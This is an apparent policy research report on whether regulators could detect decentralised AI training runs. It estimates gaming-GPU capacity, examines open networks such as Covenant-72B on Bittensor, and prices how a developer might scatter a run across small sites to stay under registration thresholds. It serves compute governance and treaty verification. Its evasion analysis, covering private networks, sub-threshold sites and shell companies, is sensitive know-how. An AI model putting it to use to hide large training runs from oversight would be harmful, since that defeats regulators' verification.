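Jon Peddie's market research firm counts the desktop graphics cards that manufacturers ship. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, gives 44.8 million for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. The second quarter's total was 12.5 million, up 10 per cent, according to Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, which implies about 11.4 million in the first. For 2024, the hardware news site TechPowerUp reported 18.2 million in the first half. Assume 35 million for the whole year:

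35 + 44.8 + 35.1 ≈ 115 million cards since the start of 2024

Some of these have broken, and many older cards are still in use. The estimate ignores both, and the two errors partly cancel out.

The next step is the speed of an average card. In the September hardware survey by Steam (2026), the online games shop, the most common card was Nvidia's RTX 5070. Nvidia rates it at about 60 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode that suits training. Nvidia's desktop cards of the last two generations, weighted by their shares in the survey, average about the same. Epoch AI has also used 16-bit speed to convert chips into H100-equivalents, so:

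60 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.06 H100-equivalents per card

115 million × 0.06 ≈ 7 million H100-equivalents

The speed is the weakest assumption. Nvidia rates the same card twice as fast in a less accurate mode, and using that rating would double the total. Laptops would also add to the total. The survey has about three recent laptop chips for every ten recent desktop cards, though the laptop chips are slower. Workstations should mostly be in the total already, because Peddie counts them as PCs.

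Seven million H100-equivalents is a little under a quarter of the world's AI chip capacity, which had probably reached about 30 million by mid-2026. In theory, that is enough for a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, nearly fifty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Universities and small companies

Small clusters are harder to count. In Epoch AI's data, smaller companies and unknown owners together held 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This is a loose upper bound on the recent chips in small clusters, because it includes untraced data-centre chips. It misses some older university hardware, because universities often keep machines for a long time and Epoch AI's Nvidia figures only go back to 2022.

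A developer would get much more from these clusters than from gaming PCs, because the clusters' chips have more memory, their network connections are faster, and someone is paid to keep them running. A hundred clusters of 100 H100s each would have as many chips as the single 10,000-chip site in the earlier examples, and the developer would need to persuade only a hundred owners.

Pooling of this kind may soon become common. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that Europe's chips are in clusters that are each too small for frontier work, and recommends preparing the infrastructure for distributed training and simplifying cross-border rules. If governments take that advice, a university cluster that exchanges model updates with distant partners will look less suspicious than it would today. But regulators can easily approach the owners of these clusters. A university, for example,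 has an address, a purchasing department and a computing manager who probably knows what the machines are doing.

### Why most of the computing power is out of reach

Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 750 million parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-1 would need at least 14 of these cards for each copy being trained.

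Few gamers own anything much larger. In Steam's memory table, 7 per cent of machines have 24 gigabytes or more of graphics memory, but the cards of that size in its list of models add up to less than 2 per cent. HotHardware noticed a similar mismatch at 16 gigabytes and suspects the survey sometimes counts system memory as graphics memory. The 16-gigabyte share then fell by more than nine points in November without a matching change in the cards. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* suggests a reporting bug may be the cause.

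Developers can get around the memory limit by splitting the model, so that each machine handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. This method suits larger models better, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the computing on each one. The machines therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis can shrink the data passed between machines up to a hundredfold and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers.

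In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) simulated how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 on gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory. Under ideal conditions, 16 million of those cards could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. But the simulation gave every card a connection of about 4 gigabits per second in each direction, even between machines. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, more than sixty times slower. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, ordinary data-parallel training could handle a model of only about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes.

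Home computers are also not always online. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, has said that Fortnite players' machines total 30 gigawatts, twice the computing capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's data-centre catalogue combined. But Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* explains that this figure covers the whole player base, which is never all online at once.

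The owner also has to pay for electricity. An RTX 5070 can draw 250 watts. If the rest of the PC needs another 100, the machine uses 0.35 kilowatt-hours every hour, which costs about 6 cents at an American price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for an H100, the card's 0.06 H100-equivalents would earn about 12 cents an hour. The owner would make about 6 cents an hour in the United States and nothing where electricity costs 35 cents per kilowatt-hour. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a customer would pay as much for computing over a home connection as for the same amount in a data centre.

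### How many owners would have to join

The table below assumes that each card runs eight hours a day and reaches 20 per cent of its peak speed, half the utilisation assumed earlier for H100s. Both figures are guesses, and the table leaves out the further losses from coordinating so many machines.

| Cards taking part | Share of the 115 million | H100-equivalents at peak | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
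| 280,000 | 0.24% | 17,000 | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.15 million | 1% | 70,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 11.5 million | 10% | 700,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 115 million | 100% | 7 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Matching the training compute of Grok 4, which is more than a year old, would take about one card in eight. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about one in 400.

The first row uses the number of GPUs that Folding@home had at its peak, so volunteers have joined in these numbers before, for medical research during a pandemic. According to Kryś and colleagues, those GPUs supplied about 94 per cent of the project's computing power, and 4.8 million ordinary processors supplied the rest.

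Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for such a network is probably too high for the hardware of the time, because it assumes every machine runs at full speed for all 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴, and the network would need around 120 days to pass 10²⁵, not 50. Kryś and colleagues add that protein simulation is very different work from AI, so speed at one does not carry over directly to the other. Newer hardware would raise the estimate, since 280,000 typical cards of today have, on paper, about seven times Folding@home's peak speed.

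Bitcoin is a better guide to what people will do for money. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network at $30 billion by multiplying one mining company's cost per unit of mining speed by the speed of the whole network. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much investment an open network can attract. Buyers of desktop graphics cards spend that much in about ten months, if the $8.8 billion that Peddie (2025) reports for one quarter in *Global add-in board market* is typical. Private owners already have plenty of hardware, but they lack a good enough reason to lend it to an open network. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as rough guides, Epoch AI thinks the largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

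A network like that could hardly be secret, because its organisers have to tell hundreds of thousands of strangers how to join. A developer who wanted secrecy would have to buy the cards. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 165,000 typical cards, which is only 1.5 per cent of one quarter's shipments and too few to notice in industry totals. But the cards alone would draw about 41 megawatts, nearly six times as much as the H100s alone. They would also need many more machines and more people to maintain them.

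### How export rules treat gaming cards

American export rules have treated the fastest gaming cards as a special case since 2023. Walton describes a limit that took effect that November on a chip's "total processing power", which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 4,800, about two and a half times the rating of an RTX 5070. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded it. Even before the rule took effect, Chinese gamers were paying more than double the RTX 4090's $1,599 list price, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia’s RTX 4090 graphics card caught up in US-China trade war* (2023).

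The limit had a large exception. High-end gaming cards could still qualify for export to China because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse the exception in particular cases.

That distinction depends on the manufacturer's intended use, and buyers may use the cards differently. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory or a shape that suits data centres. Nvidia's software licence forbids data-centre use, but IAPS thinks a determined engineering team could solve the practical problems. It estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. This would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly,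 though not to keep up with the frontier. Better rules and enforcement might cut the number of cards to about a third of that.

IAPS still recommended keeping the exception for now, because chip designers could probably find a way around any technical definition. It wanted the Bureau to refuse blacklisted buyers, exclude future cards well suited to large AI workloads, and make exporters check their customers. These measures apply to exports, so they would do little about a developer who buys cards domestically.

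### What a register would ask of owners

Most proposals for tracking chips concern data-centre hardware. Even the strictest registration threshold, 16 H100-equivalents, would not affect households, because an owner would need about 264 typical gaming cards to reach it. A very large gaming café or a university with several computer rooms might have that many. If the rule also counted memory, as Rahman recommends, about 107 cards would be enough, because they hold as much as 16 H100s, and many more cafés and computer rooms would have to register.

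A register of individual cards would be a much bigger undertaking, starting with at least 115 million entries and growing by roughly 45 million a year at the 2025 rate. To keep it accurate, owners would have to report every card they sold, gave away or threw out. Inspectors could not easily check the entries, since the cards are in private homes. Such a register would make it hard to dismiss Mueller's warning that compute governance leads to surveillance of ordinary computing.

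Adding desktop cards to a register would bring little benefit. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped 3.75 million data-centre GPUs and 11.2 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2026. A register that left out the desktop cards would have a quarter as many entries as one that included them, but it would cover about 85 per cent of the new computing power even if each data-centre GPU were no faster than an H100. If each were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's figure for a Blackwell chip, the register would cover about 93 per cent.

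Regulators could cover part of the remainder without involving ordinary owners. Shops and distributors could report anyone who buys hundreds of cards, much as banks report large cash transactions. Buyers could weaken this check by splitting their orders, as they can with cloud rentals. Regulators could also limit a register to cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which are the most useful for training. Fewer than one in fifty machines in Steam's survey have such a card.

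## Open training networks that publish their own activity

Regulators can find the best-known distributed training runs without a register of graphics cards, because the organisers advertise them. An open network depends on strangers joining, so its organisers have to publicise their runs.

### Why an open network keeps public records

A stranger who wants to contribute has to know which model the network is training, what software to run and when to submit the work. Anyone who joins halfway through also needs a copy of the current model. If the network pays contributors, they will want to see that the payments are real. The organisers have to check each contribution, since a stranger could send in junk or copy someone else's work.

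Some networks keep these records on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, used Bittensor, a blockchain divided into "subnets" that each pay participants for a particular kind of task. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, describes the records as transparent and time-stamped.

Some of the publicity is optional. Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants to INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research did the same for its 40-billion-parameter Consilience. Both could have told outsiders much less, but they released the models. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes open-sourcing AI as the company's only mission. A developer with other aims could use similar training methods without publishing anything.

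### What outsiders could learn about Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments:

6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone with suitable hardware could take part without asking permission. A participant went through these steps:

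1. Open a storage folder with the internet company Cloudflare, and post its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain.
2. Download the current model and an assigned share of the training data.
3. Train for 30 steps, in a window of about 20 minutes, and upload a compressed update to the folder.
4. Wait for a validator to score the update. The validator is a participant that checks other people's work, mainly by testing whether an update reduces the model's error on a small sample of text. If an update helped more with random text than with the participant's own share, it received a negative score, because the participant might have copied it.
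5. Download the best updates, up to 20 in each round, and average them into the shared model.

These steps let outsiders see a good deal of the run. The blockchain listed the participants' ID numbers and where their updates were stored. Given the 146-fold compression, each update would have been about 2 gigabytes. Covenant AI also released copies of the model during training. Epoch AI wrote about the run in December 2025, more than two months before Covenant AI announced the finished model.

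An outsider could even have estimated the amount of training. Lidin and colleagues report about 6,190 rounds with an average of 16.9 accepted updates. In each of its 30 steps, a participant was supposed to process 192 passages of 2,048 tokens:

6,190 × 16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 1.23 × 10¹² tokens

That is 12 per cent above the reported total. Covenant AI also had to estimate the number of tokens, because participants sent in only their updates and could speed up their own machines. It used much the same calculation, but corrected for failed uploads.

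The methods in the earlier sections would probably have missed all of this. Participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 20 kilowatts. The strictest registration proposal, with its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, would have required every site to register, but an electricity company would have had little reason to notice any of them, and satellite images would probably not have revealed them.

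### What the public record leaves out

The blockchain identified participants only by number. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 IDs and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change hands. But the true number could be lower, since one operator might hold several IDs.

It is also unclear where the contributors' machines were. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, describes anonymous contributors on home internet connections. But few people keep eight B200s at home, and Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the cost of renting that many at about $50 an hour, so most of the machines were probably in data centres.

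Participants' hardware is partly visible. Each participant was expected to contribute at least eight B200s, and some contributed more. Covenant AI could usually tell when a participant had become faster, but the speedup could have come from better chips or improved software.

A regulator with legal powers could probably learn more than the public can by obtaining records from Cloudflare, which presumably has account details for the storage folders and logs of the IP addresses used to upload to them. Those addresses could lead to the sites, or to the cloud companies that rented out the machines.

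### Which networks are still training

The clearest activity in the second half of 2026 is on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, where Covenant AI trained its model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest now held there, in which each contestant downloads the current best model, trains it further in private and submits the result. A submission replaces the current best model only if it makes measurably smaller errors on the same test text. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, the network compared 2,163 submissions with the best model at the time, and 203 of them replaced it.

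The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and averages 62.3 per cent across 11 benchmarks, against 57.6 per cent for the much larger Covenant-72B. The network published these comparisons, but the model's training compute is hard to estimate because contestants chose their own data, hardware and training time. Two hundred H100s running for the whole 70 days at 40 per cent utilisation could have matched Covenant-72B's total compute, but the published account doesn't show whether the contestants used more or less than that.

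| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | About 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | The developer only |
| Teutonic-I | 2026 | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Anyone |

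The Consilience figure assumes the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues list for it. Parameter counts are a poor guide to the size of a run. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used less than 1/700 of the compute, because its developer stopped training after about two days. Parameter count is also a poor guide to the size of a May 2026 demonstration on another Bittensor subnet, which Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four sites.

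A larger contest may follow on Subnet 3. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a 110-billion-parameter model for that subnet, so far contains only random numbers for contestants to start from.

Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, the machines on Psyche coordinate entirely through the Solana blockchain, so outsiders should be able to see at least that a run is under way. Nous promised to publish the software and planned to train several models in parallel after Consilience. Pluralis has a public dashboard, which Epoch AI used in its survey of these networks.

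Prime Intellect published detailed timings for INTELLECT-1, but it trained the later INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised setting. The company is still active, though *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a coding agent rather than an open training run.

### How far the networks are behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI called Covenant AI's network the largest active one it had found, with an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a frontier data centre, could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 300 times as fast.

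The real gap between Covenant-72B and the Atlanta site was probably much bigger. At Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the run would have finished in six days. Covenant AI launched it on 12 September 2025, and it was still going when Epoch AI wrote about it 108 days later. Its average speed up to then can't have been much above 5 × 10¹⁶, nearly 6,000 times slower than the Atlanta site. Epoch AI may have used the chips' rated speed, since two dozen participants' hardware could in theory reach about 9 × 10¹⁷ at 8-bit precision. Even for a run this public, an outside estimate of speed could apparently be off by a factor of more than ten.

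Comparing chips gives a smaller gap. Clark estimates in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used around 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Covenant-72B's chips were equivalent to about 400 H100s, compared with 300,000 at the largest data centres of late 2025. Gensyn, a marketplace for AI computing, may now be the largest open network by advertised capacity. It reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s when it opened in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. That would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, but the machines serve separate customers, and nobody has shown that they could all work on one model.

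Compute has also grown more slowly than the long-run trend of twentyfold a year. Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had finished about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for frontier training, so the open networks were not catching up. No larger open run with a known compute total seems to have followed. If growth continued at fivefold a year from March 2026, an open network would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028, or in spring 2027 if the twentyfold trend resumed.

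### Finding a run is easier than stopping it

An open network has no single owner whom a regulator could order to switch it off. Covenant AI accidentally tested what happens when the main organiser disappears.

In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor after a dispute with Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's subnets and shut down some of its infrastructure without anyone else's agreement. Three people formally manage upgrades to Bittensor, but Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controls all three. Steeves responded publicly but didn't address the claims.

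If Dare is right, a government might be able to cut off the payments by pressuring one person. Covenant-72B had other weak points, since it relied on Cloudflare for storage and its participants fell out of sync when its validator crashed. The dispute also shows that the rewards can lose value quickly, as Bittensor's currency fell 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement.

But Subnet 3 came back within days. BlockEden.xyz says community members restarted it from the public software without a central operator. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes a complete rebuild by Steeves, with a first model on 13 April. The second account seems more likely, since Steeves is the first named author of the Teutonic-I report. If so, the recovery is weaker evidence that nobody can stop such a network, because the most powerful person involved wanted it to continue. A government trying to shut it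 down would presumably have ordered him to stop too.

The departure did set the network back. Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported plans to train it in May. The model the subnet produced by August had 8.6 billion parameters. A regulator who can't shut a network down may still be able to keep it small by removing its best engineers or making its payments unreliable.

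Intervening late is less useful. Covenant AI's first public copy of the model already outperformed earlier finished models from distributed runs, and anyone could download it. If a regulator had stopped the run the next day, people would still have had a working model and the software to continue training it. LambdaClass advertises Psyche as "censorship-resistant", and freely available copies help make that true whatever happens to the blockchain.

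### Can a verifier ignore open networks?

Today's open networks are of little concern to a treaty verifier, at least if the treaty's limit is 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, because they are easy to find and thousands of times smaller than the frontier. Their training methods could still be a concern, because they work just as well without the public record.

Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor, trained Orion-100B in 2026 on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which it rented from several cloud providers in five American data centres. It did not let outsiders join. The run used about a fifteen-thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it does not show whether a large run could be hidden. But outsiders know about it mainly because Cruz wrote a report.

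Running a private network is also easier in some ways, because an organisation that controls all its machines doesn't need spare participants or safeguards against cheating. Macrocosmos's open run in June 2025 collapsed almost immediately because of overload and attacks by participants. Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active participants per round but used updates from only 16.9, so nearly a third of the submitted work was wasted. A private organisation still has to obtain chips and employ people to maintain them, and a verifier would have to look for the chips and staff instead.

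Open runs could help with that search. Covenant-72B ran for months at known times and accepted updates from about 17 participants per round on average. If some participants agreed to share their power readings and connection records, researchers could check how many of their sites each detection method would have found.

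## What hiding a run costs in efficiency, money and time

A private developer who distributed a training run to avoid detection would need more computation to get the same result, even if nobody was looking for the run. That would require more chips, more time or both. Extra chips cost money, and extra time gives a regulator longer to find the run.

### Why more copies waste compute

In DiLoCo, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can undo some of what they learned. Rahman compares this to two copies descending parallel valleys with a hill between them, where their average may land on the hill. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares it to merging models fine-tuned for different tasks, because changes that help one model can conflict with changes that help another. The problem gets worse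 with more copies and with longer gaps between exchanges.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using at most four copies. The table gives the change in loss, which is the model's error in predicting text, compared with ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data.

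| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger. With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. DiLoCo with a single copy also beat ordinary training at every model size, so its outer optimiser seems to help even when training isn't distributed.

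Losses at this scale also look modest in practice. Epoch AI compares INTELLECT-1, which was trained on up to 14 machines, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute to train. The two have similar benchmark scores.

### From eight copies to ten thousand

Making up for a 1 per cent increase in loss takes about 22 per cent more compute, based on the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results. In that formula, loss is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 0.0985. The researchers gave every model about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the size.

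Epoch AI used these experiments to estimate that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. It then extended the trend to 10,000 copies. Eight copies are three doublings and 10,000 are about 13.3, so if every doubling costs the same:

1.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.145 times the compute for each doubling

1.145^13.3 ≈ 6 times the compute for 10,000 copies

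Epoch AI calls this a naive calculation, and the result depends heavily on which model's data it uses. The factor is 3.7 using only the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model and 34 using only those for the 35-million-parameter model. Frontier models are far larger than either, which suggests a lower figure.

However, newer experiments cast doubt on the assumption that each doubling of the number of copies increases the loss by the same amount. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 copies. With DiLoCo's standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model), eight copies increased the loss by 1.7 per cent. If each doubling had the same effect, 96 copies would have increased it by just under 4 per cent, but the actual increase was 12 per cent. The model trained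 with 96 copies was worse than a conventionally trained 178-million-parameter model that used an eighth of the compute.

Changing the optimiser removed most of the penalty. With the best alternative, loss at 96 copies was 2.1 per cent higher than when the same optimiser trained a single model conventionally. It was 3.9 per cent higher than in the study's best conventional run, which used a different optimiser. Interpolation between the study's two model sizes suggests that the 3.9 per cent gap is equivalent to about a 2.3-fold difference in compute.

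Belilovsky and colleagues also found that drift explains less of the penalty than researchers had thought. When 64 copies of the smaller model exchanged updates after every step, leaving almost no time for drift, the standard optimiser still increased the loss by nearly 10 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when they exchanged updates every 30 steps. The main problem seems to be noise. Each copy works on a small share of the batch, so its estimate of which way to move is less reliable, and the standard optimiser concentrates the errors in directions to which the model is especially sensitive. Exchanging updates more often would therefore not remove the penalty. The sites would have to go back to sharing gradients before each step, which requires the heavy traffic of ordinary training.

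A better way of combining the copies also helps. Horoi and colleagues replaced simple averaging with a rule borrowed from model merging and tested it with up to 128 copies. When Belilovsky and colleagues tested this rule with 64 copies of the larger model, it closed about three-fifths of the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training.

Even 128 copies is far fewer than 10,000, and a batch can be split among only so many copies before each has too little data. In the 96-copy experiment, a batch of 2 million tokens gave each copy about ten passages of text. Split among 10,000 copies, the same batch would give each one 200 tokens, or a tenth of a passage. Large models use larger batches, but even DeepSeek v3's batches of 63 million tokens would give each of 10,000 copies only about three passages.

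### Compression and memory

Compression makes the updates smaller but less accurate. To limit the error, a site can store what it left out of one update and add it to the next. Based mainly on the results of Covenant-72B, Rahman assumes that compressing updates 150-fold wastes only 1 per cent of the compute.

Limited memory can reduce efficiency much more. Every site in basic DiLoCo holds the whole model, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. A developer can still put a lot of compute into a small model by training it on more data, but with diminishing returns. Assuming that training takes six operations per parameter for each token and is most efficient at 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10²⁵ FLOP is to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. If the sites could hold only 100 billion parameters, using the same compute would require 16.7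 trillion tokens, or 167 per parameter. A developer with one large site could get an equally good model with less compute.

Some of this is not waste. Rahman points out that companies often overtrain small models on purpose because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. But they do so in moderation, and developers who scatter a run may not be able to choose how much they overtrain.

Splitting the model between sites would allow a larger one, but compressing the results that the sites pass to each other loses more information.

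### The price of crossing each threshold

Rahman combined these losses into a single calculation, which multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor for each source of loss. In the runs that Rahman considers, long gaps between exchanges waste about 2 to 10 per cent of the compute. The number of copies has the largest effect, wasting between 10 and 85 per cent. A last adjustment reduces the total again if the AI model is too small for the amount of training. The result is "quality-adjusted" compute, the amount that a well-planned run at one site would need to produce an equally good model.

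The table shows the cheapest hardware that would reach each threshold in about two years while keeping every site below the strictest proposed registration limit. The lowest threshold comes from MIRI's proposed treaty, the middle one from the European Union's AI Act and the highest from California's SB 53. The third column is the fourth divided by Rahman's efficiency figures.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Hardware | Operations performed | After scattering losses | Quality-adjusted |
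|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Scattering wastes little at the lowest threshold, but at the highest the developer spends $3.8 billion and gets a model about as good as a conventional run could produce with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the nominal 10²⁶. Returns also diminish as spending rises. Rahman estimates that $441 million of hardware would yield 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, so spending more than eight times as much yields less than twice the quality-adjusted compute.

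These prices are a little misleading as the cost of breaking a rule, because a limit on training compute would normally count every operation performed, however efficiently it was used. The $31 million run performs 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would pass a limit of 10²⁵ long before it finished. But its quality-adjusted compute is only 6.4 × 10²⁴, so a developer who wanted a model as good as one from a conventional run of 10²⁵ operations would have to spend considerably more than $31 million.

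The cost rises from $31 million to $3.8 billion for only ten times the compute, although efficiency is about the same, at 37 and 39 per cent. The likely reason is that the chips in the larger run, where Rahman's model divides each copy between sites, spend most of their time waiting. By the paper's own figures, that run has about 140 times as many chips but performs only nine times as many operations.

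If the extra cost comes from waiting on connections, it depends heavily on connection speed. Rahman assumes 100 Mbit/s, at which a scattered run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as a run at one site. The scattered run would cost $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s and $13 million at 1 Gbit/s. INTELLECT-1's machines had connections at least five times as fast as Rahman assumes. A developer with similar connections might pay far less than $3.8 billion to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so regulators shouldn't rely on that cost as a deterrent.

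### How far to trust these prices

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies and to models at least ten times larger. Rahman says the extrapolations usually understate the developer's prospects, but also illustrates their uncertainty with an example in which less favourable assumptions about dividing a model between sites reduce the quality-adjusted compute of one large run by 49 per cent.

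Covenant-72B is the best real test so far, and Rahman reports that it matched or exceeded predictions. But it tested the size of the model much more than the number of copies. It had at most 20 updates in a round, barely outside the range Rahman had already used.

The experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues went well beyond that range. With 96 copies, the standard optimiser kept less than an eighth of the compute, and the best one kept about 40 per cent. The 26 per cent that Rahman's model predicts for about a hundred copies is therefore plausible, but a developer could do much better or worse depending on the method. The models in those experiments were also hundreds of times smaller than the ones Rahman has in mind, and larger models should lose less.

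Data may be a bigger obstacle. Rahman assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh text and acknowledges that this is generous, since the largest runs would need "tens of trillions" of tokens. The paper's own figures imply even more. The 10²⁶ run trains a model with 180 billion parameters:

2.54 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.35 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 235 trillion tokens, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek v3 trained on. The same calculation gives 28 trillion for the 10²⁵ run, nearly twice DeepSeek v3's total. A developer without that much text could repeat what it had, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a limit on how much repetition can help. A shortage of data would make the model worse without reducing the number of operations, so the run could still cross the legal threshold.

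Rahman's prices include servers and networking but leave out electricity, buildings and staff. Electricity would probably add little. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, it comes to about $4,500 a chip over two years, compared with about $50,000 per H100 for Rahman's hardware. Ten technicians paid $100,000 a year would add $2 million over the same two years, a noticeable but manageable addition to a $31 million run. Secrecy could cost more than electricity or staff, because the developer might need shell companies, false paperwork and chips from sellers who charge extra to skip checks on the buyer. Nobody seems to have estimated those costs.

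### Why the length of the run matters

All three prices assume that the developer can take about two years. That limit comes from an argument about when a long run stops being worthwhile. Chips and training methods improve and budgets grow, so a developer who starts later may finish with a better model. If g stands for the yearly growth rate of each, in natural logarithms, the longest sensible run is:

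T = 1 ÷ (g for hardware + g for software + g for spending)

At present rates: 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or 4.5 months

Under a strict treaty: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

The first line uses current estimates of progress. The second uses rates that Rahman chose after corresponding with the people who drafted MIRI's treaty. These rates are guesses about a world in which governments have slowed AI down. A developer who wanted to keep up with today's frontier would have only 4.5 months, and would need more than five times as many chips to do the same work. That alone would raise the cost from $31 million to about $165 million, before counting the efficiency lost by adding more copies.

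Rahman also states that the runs would exceed the thresholds "by wide margins" even if they lasted only six months. That can't be true of the three runs priced here, which take the full two years to reach their targets. Reaching those targets in six months would require about four times the hardware, or more.

A developer who only wants to cross a fixed threshold doesn't have to keep up with competitors. It could save money by using fewer chips for longer, but each additional month gives others another chance to notice the run.

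### Sites multiplied by months

Suppose that each site has the same small chance, q, of giving the run away in any month, and that finding one site exposes the whole operation. With n sites running for m months:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × m)

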